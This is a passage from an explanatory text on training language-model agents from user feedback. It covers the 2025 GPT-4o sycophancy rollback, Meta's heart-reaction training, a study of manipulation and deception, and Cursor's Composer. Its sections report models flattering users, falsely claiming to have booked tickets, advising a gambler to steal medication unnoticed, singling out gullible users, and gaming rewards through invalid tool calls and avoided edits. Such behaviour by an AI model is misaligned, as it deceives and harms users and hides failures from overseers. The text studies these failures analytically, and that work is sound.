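RESPECT reduces each reaction to a label, so "no, the one with the longer tail" and "no" teach the agent the same thing. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, describe a way to use the whole message that requires neither labels nor a reward model. They show the language model the user's reply as if it had arrived before the answer, and measure how this changes the probability of each word the model wrote. The score for word $y_i$ is

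$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $x$ is the conversation up to that point, $o$ is the user's reply, $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before the word and π is the probability that the model gives. Training makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely.

In their example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains: "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.8, but gives it only 0.08 when the complaint is added to its input. The comma's score is ln(0.08 / 0.8) = −2.3. The word "YES" might go from 0.9 to 0.95, for a score of about 0.05. The training therefore discourages the unwanted explanation and barely changes the answer, although nobody marked which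 part was wrong.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. On AlpacaEval, a general test of chatbot answers, one model's score rose from 37.9 to 46.1, while the other three gained between 0.9 and 2.6 points. The model that gained most also became slightly worse at difficult mathematics and coding questions, where its score fell from 9.0 to 7.8. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original answers, so all four models were learning from complaints about other models' mistakes. The gains might be larger for a model that learns from complaints about its own. The researchers also tested whether a model could adapt to one person in this way, but the users in that test were simulated.

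The method assumes that the model improves when it is given the user's reply. If a user insists on something false and the model gives in, the training will make the model more likely to repeat the falsehood to other people.

### From a late reaction to the action that caused it

The scores for single words are a form of credit assignment, and other researchers have applied the same idea to an agent's actions. The clearest example is *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper in which a language model looks back at each decision in a finished game, reads what happened afterwards and writes advice for that moment. The agent then reconsiders the decision with that advice. An action gets credit if it becomes more likely and blame if it becomes less likely.

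The researchers checked this in a very simple game where the agent has to walk left to fetch a key and then right to open a door, and where the correct credit for every step can be calculated exactly. The standard approach estimates this credit by playing the game out many times and averaging the results. Their method needed about a hundredth as much play. On four harder tasks in a grid world, agents trained this way became about as good as conventionally trained ones with much less practice. However, all the rewards came from the game, so the experiments didn't test the method on complaints from people, which can be about the wrong thing.

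*Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) describes a similar method, in which a model reassesses each recorded action based on its immediate result. The model is also given the original instruction, so it can judge whether the result was what the person wanted.

Detailed feedback can help a lot when it is accurate. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model to solve problems using a second model's comments. The model scored 16.11 points higher when trained with comments on each step of its reasoning than when trained on whether its answer was right or wrong. It also scored 5.27 points higher than when it was shown a correct solution, apparently because the comments changed only the steps that had failed.

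*UserRL* (2025) reports the opposite pattern for agents that converse with simulated users. Training worked better with one score for the whole conversation than with finely graded scores for individual turns. The two findings are compatible if the graded scores were often wrong about which turn mattered. A single score is cruder, but it avoids that error because it doesn't single out any turn.

Methods that compare an agent's choices before and after it reads a comment only work if the agent can process text. The neural networks that play Overcooked receive a description of the kitchen as a list of numbers, so they can't take a written complaint as input. A developer could still use RESPECT's approach, in which one model labels the actions and another learns from the labeled actions. If the person types "I've already got a dish" just after the agent picks one up, a language model can find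 that moment in the play log and label the action as negative. But players are busy during the game, so many complaints will have to wait for the review. By then, "you kept getting in my way" could refer to any of several dozen steps, and a rule that looks back eight actions will not find them.

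## User ratings as a reward signal: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, so developers can collect users' reactions without inferring them from conversation. In April 2025, OpenAI used these ratings as one of several rewards when it trained an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was so sycophantic (eager to flatter and agree) that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on April 29 and a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

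### The release and the withdrawal

On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began releasing the update in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. It finished the release the next day. By Sunday, the company knew something was wrong. The model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, OpenAI removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

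OpenAI trains its models with many reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have combined to cause the sycophancy by weakening the primary reward signal, which had been limiting it. The company said the ratings "likely" amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also found cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, but no evidence of a broad effect. In its first account, OpenAI instead blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account includes a test of the same update without the ratings, so they do not establish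 how much of the problem the ratings caused.

An invented example shows how a reward signal can be harmless until something else changes. Suppose a person asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. The primary signal gives 0.8 to an answer that points out the flaw and 0.6 to one that praises the plan. The signal based on user ratings gives 0.5 to the first answer and 0.9 to the second. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted total of the two signals.

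| Weight on primary signal | Weight on ratings | Points out the flaw | Praises the plan |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

Adding the ratings narrows the gap between the honest answer and praise, but the honest answer still scores higher. Praise scores higher only after another change halves the weight of the primary signal. A developer who tested the ratings without that other change would have found nothing wrong.

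### Good test results and a bad feeling

Before the release, OpenAI ran the update through its standard tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of people, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Employees who specialise in how the models behave had also spent time talking to the updated model. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The company had to choose between its metrics and the testers' impressions, and it released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

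The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it partly measured the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how much people use the product. If people give high ratings to flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in the test. The acceptance test in the Overcooked experiment had a similar weakness, because it used the same clone as the training.

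OpenAI has since committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results are good and the only evidence against the model is people's impressions. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it now plans to announce even small updates.

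OpenAI kept using ratings. In its first account, it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and in August it reported in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had "changed how we use feedback", without explaining how. Long-term satisfaction is still a measure of what people like. When OpenAI prepared to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, only 0.1% of users still chatted with it each day, but more than 20,000 people had signed petitions to keep it, according to The Decoder. They were attached to the restored version, not the one OpenAI had withdrawn, but their attachment doesn't show whether the restored version was good for them.

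### When people approve of what harms them

A rating records whether someone was pleased when they clicked. That is usually related to whether the agent served them well, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down generally means something went wrong. But people may enjoy hearing that they are right, bad advice may not cause trouble until weeks later, and people can't object to a mistake they haven't seen.

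Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this gap in conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. They used software to flag conversations that could leave a person with false beliefs, or in which the person handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to Claude. In a sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases received a thumbs-up more often than average.

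This does not prove that people were rewarding the harmful part. People who ask for help with a relationship may rate more generously than people who ask for help with a spreadsheet. But some people who sent messages Claude had written for them clearly regretted it, and came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

Asking for a rating later would catch some of these cases but not all, because most of the people who acted on a false belief that Claude had supported still held it when the conversation ended.

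### Training for hearts

A Meta experiment isolates the effect of users' reactions much better than OpenAI's accounts do. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a message in Meta AI. Users leave one on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages.

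The researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which would receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They then combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to the three new versions.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million messages | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
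|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase in the last row is solid, but the 9.7% increase in the row above could be anything from under 1% to almost 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every message as independent although one person can send many. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the helpfulness score of the version with that increase fell by 16%.

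The goodbyes are a form of reward hacking, much like the exploits in reward code. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to have one. The reward model learned this association, so the chatbot trained on its scores learned to say goodbye. In one published example, it did so on every turn while the user was still typing. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

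The chatbot also became more cheerful, which may be an improvement for people who want company. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because people rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

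### Simulated users who reward harm

The chatbots that OpenAI and Meta trained were irritating or too agreeable. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied how much worse this could get in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from other language models, which played the users and scored each reply from 1 to 10. They counted the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model with KTO, the method that had done badly in the picture game. They repeated this cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

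They used 28 scenarios of four types:

- **Therapy:** a user wants to do something harmful, such as go back to gambling, and rates the model highly if it agrees.
- **Booking:** the model tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see this and dislikes hearing about errors.
- **Advice:** a user is unsure whether to try something risky, and gives better ratings later in the conversation if they go ahead.
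- **Politics:** a user asks a question that reveals their opinion, and likes agreement.

The original model had safety training and rarely did anything harmful, except in some of the advice scenarios. Within a few cycles, harmful behaviour appeared in all four types of scenario. In the booking scenarios, the model told people that it had bought tickets when it had not. In one therapy conversation, it encouraged a pharmacist with a gambling problem to sell medication from work and gave her tips on avoiding detection.

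Real users would not all reward such answers, so the researchers reran the therapy scenarios with only 2% of users rewarding them. The model learned to identify these users and gave harmful advice mostly to them. Suppose, with invented ratings, that the 2% give harmful advice a 9 and good advice a 5, while everyone else gives them 2 and 8. A model that always gives good advice averages 7.94, and one that gives harmful advice only to the 2% averages 8.02. Although the averages differ by only 0.08, the model can still learn to treat the 2% differently because each conversation contributes its own rating to training. A developer who watched only the average would see a slight improvement.

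At first, a note about each user's character identified the 2% of users as gullible or dependent. In a follow-up where half the users rewarded harm, the researchers replaced this clue with the user's favourite colour, and the model learned faster which users to mislead. When the users' opening messages gave no clue, the model tried to distinguish the two groups during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded harm and in 20% of those with users who did not.

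### Remedies that partly worked

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when they made up to 75% of the data. The examples improved the model's results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful behaviour, the trained model's scores on those tests were indistinguishable from the original model's, even without the added examples.

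Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before each round of training. They tried four versions, including one that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every scenario. In the booking scenarios, the trained model stopped claiming to have bought the tickets and instead talked people out of their plans, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination. In the therapy and politics scenarios, it learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

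The researchers found similar effects in three sizes of another model, Gemma 2, but no real people took part. They also designed the scenarios to reward misconduct, so the booking tool never worked and risky choices turned out well. The experiment therefore shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often products show these effects. Its most useful finding for a developer is that a small group of unusual raters can change how an agent treats them without changing the averages much. Some people may also deliberately distort their feedback to push an agent towards behaviour they want.

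### A coding agent updated every five hours

Some companies now routinely retrain products on users' sessions. Daily Dose of Data Science reported that by March 2026 the software company Cursor was releasing a new version of its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from sessions with the current version, converts people's responses into rewards and adjusts the model. It then runs a set of coding tests and releases the new version if nothing has got much worse. Because the cycle is short, the model learns mostly from its own recent behaviour rather than an older version's.

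In an A/B test, Composer's edits remained in people's code 2.28% more often, and people sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often. Jackson and colleagues do not give the number of users or the margin of error. Keeping an edit is better evidence than a thumbs-up because the person was willing to build on it, but people also keep code with bugs they haven't noticed.

The team describes two ways the reward failed. Composer works by issuing commands called tool calls, for instance to read a file. The training software originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. The team fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad examples.

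Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made. It could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead, and it edited less and less. Some of those questions were probably useful, so the team could not penalise them all. They changed the reward until the rate of editing stabilised.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to go unnoticed with real users, because people trying to get work done will object. This is plausible for code that doesn't run. But the team discovered the drop in editing by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and users won't complain about a failure that looks to them like success, as in the booking scenarios.

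### Ratings in games with a score

In Overcooked, a developer can compare people's ratings of an agent with the number of soups the team delivers, and the two can differ considerably. In Forced Coordination, the neural network scored much higher than the editable tree, but a developer looking only at the ratings would have had little reason to choose it.

Developers could also use the score to detect a problem similar to Composer's excessive questions. If complaints about collisions lower an agent's reward, the agent can avoid them by standing in a corner. The person may rate it higher for keeping out of the way, but the team will deliver fewer soups. A developer who sees ratings rise while the score falls has reason to watch the recording before accepting the update.

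The score shouldn't always decide the choice, because someone may want the agent to leave the dishes alone even if that means one or two fewer soups. The developer can show the person both results and ask which agent they want. That answer is better informed than a thumbs-up straight after the game.

Much of what people do with agents in games has no such number. The Minecraft mission has a specification for the house, but two friends who build one for fun do not, and no counter in the Playhouse recorded whether the solver had brought the right duck. The developer then has to find other evidence that does not depend on the person being pleased. The developer can at least use the play log to check whether the agent did what it claimed, for example by checking the chest when the agent types that it has put 20 logs there.
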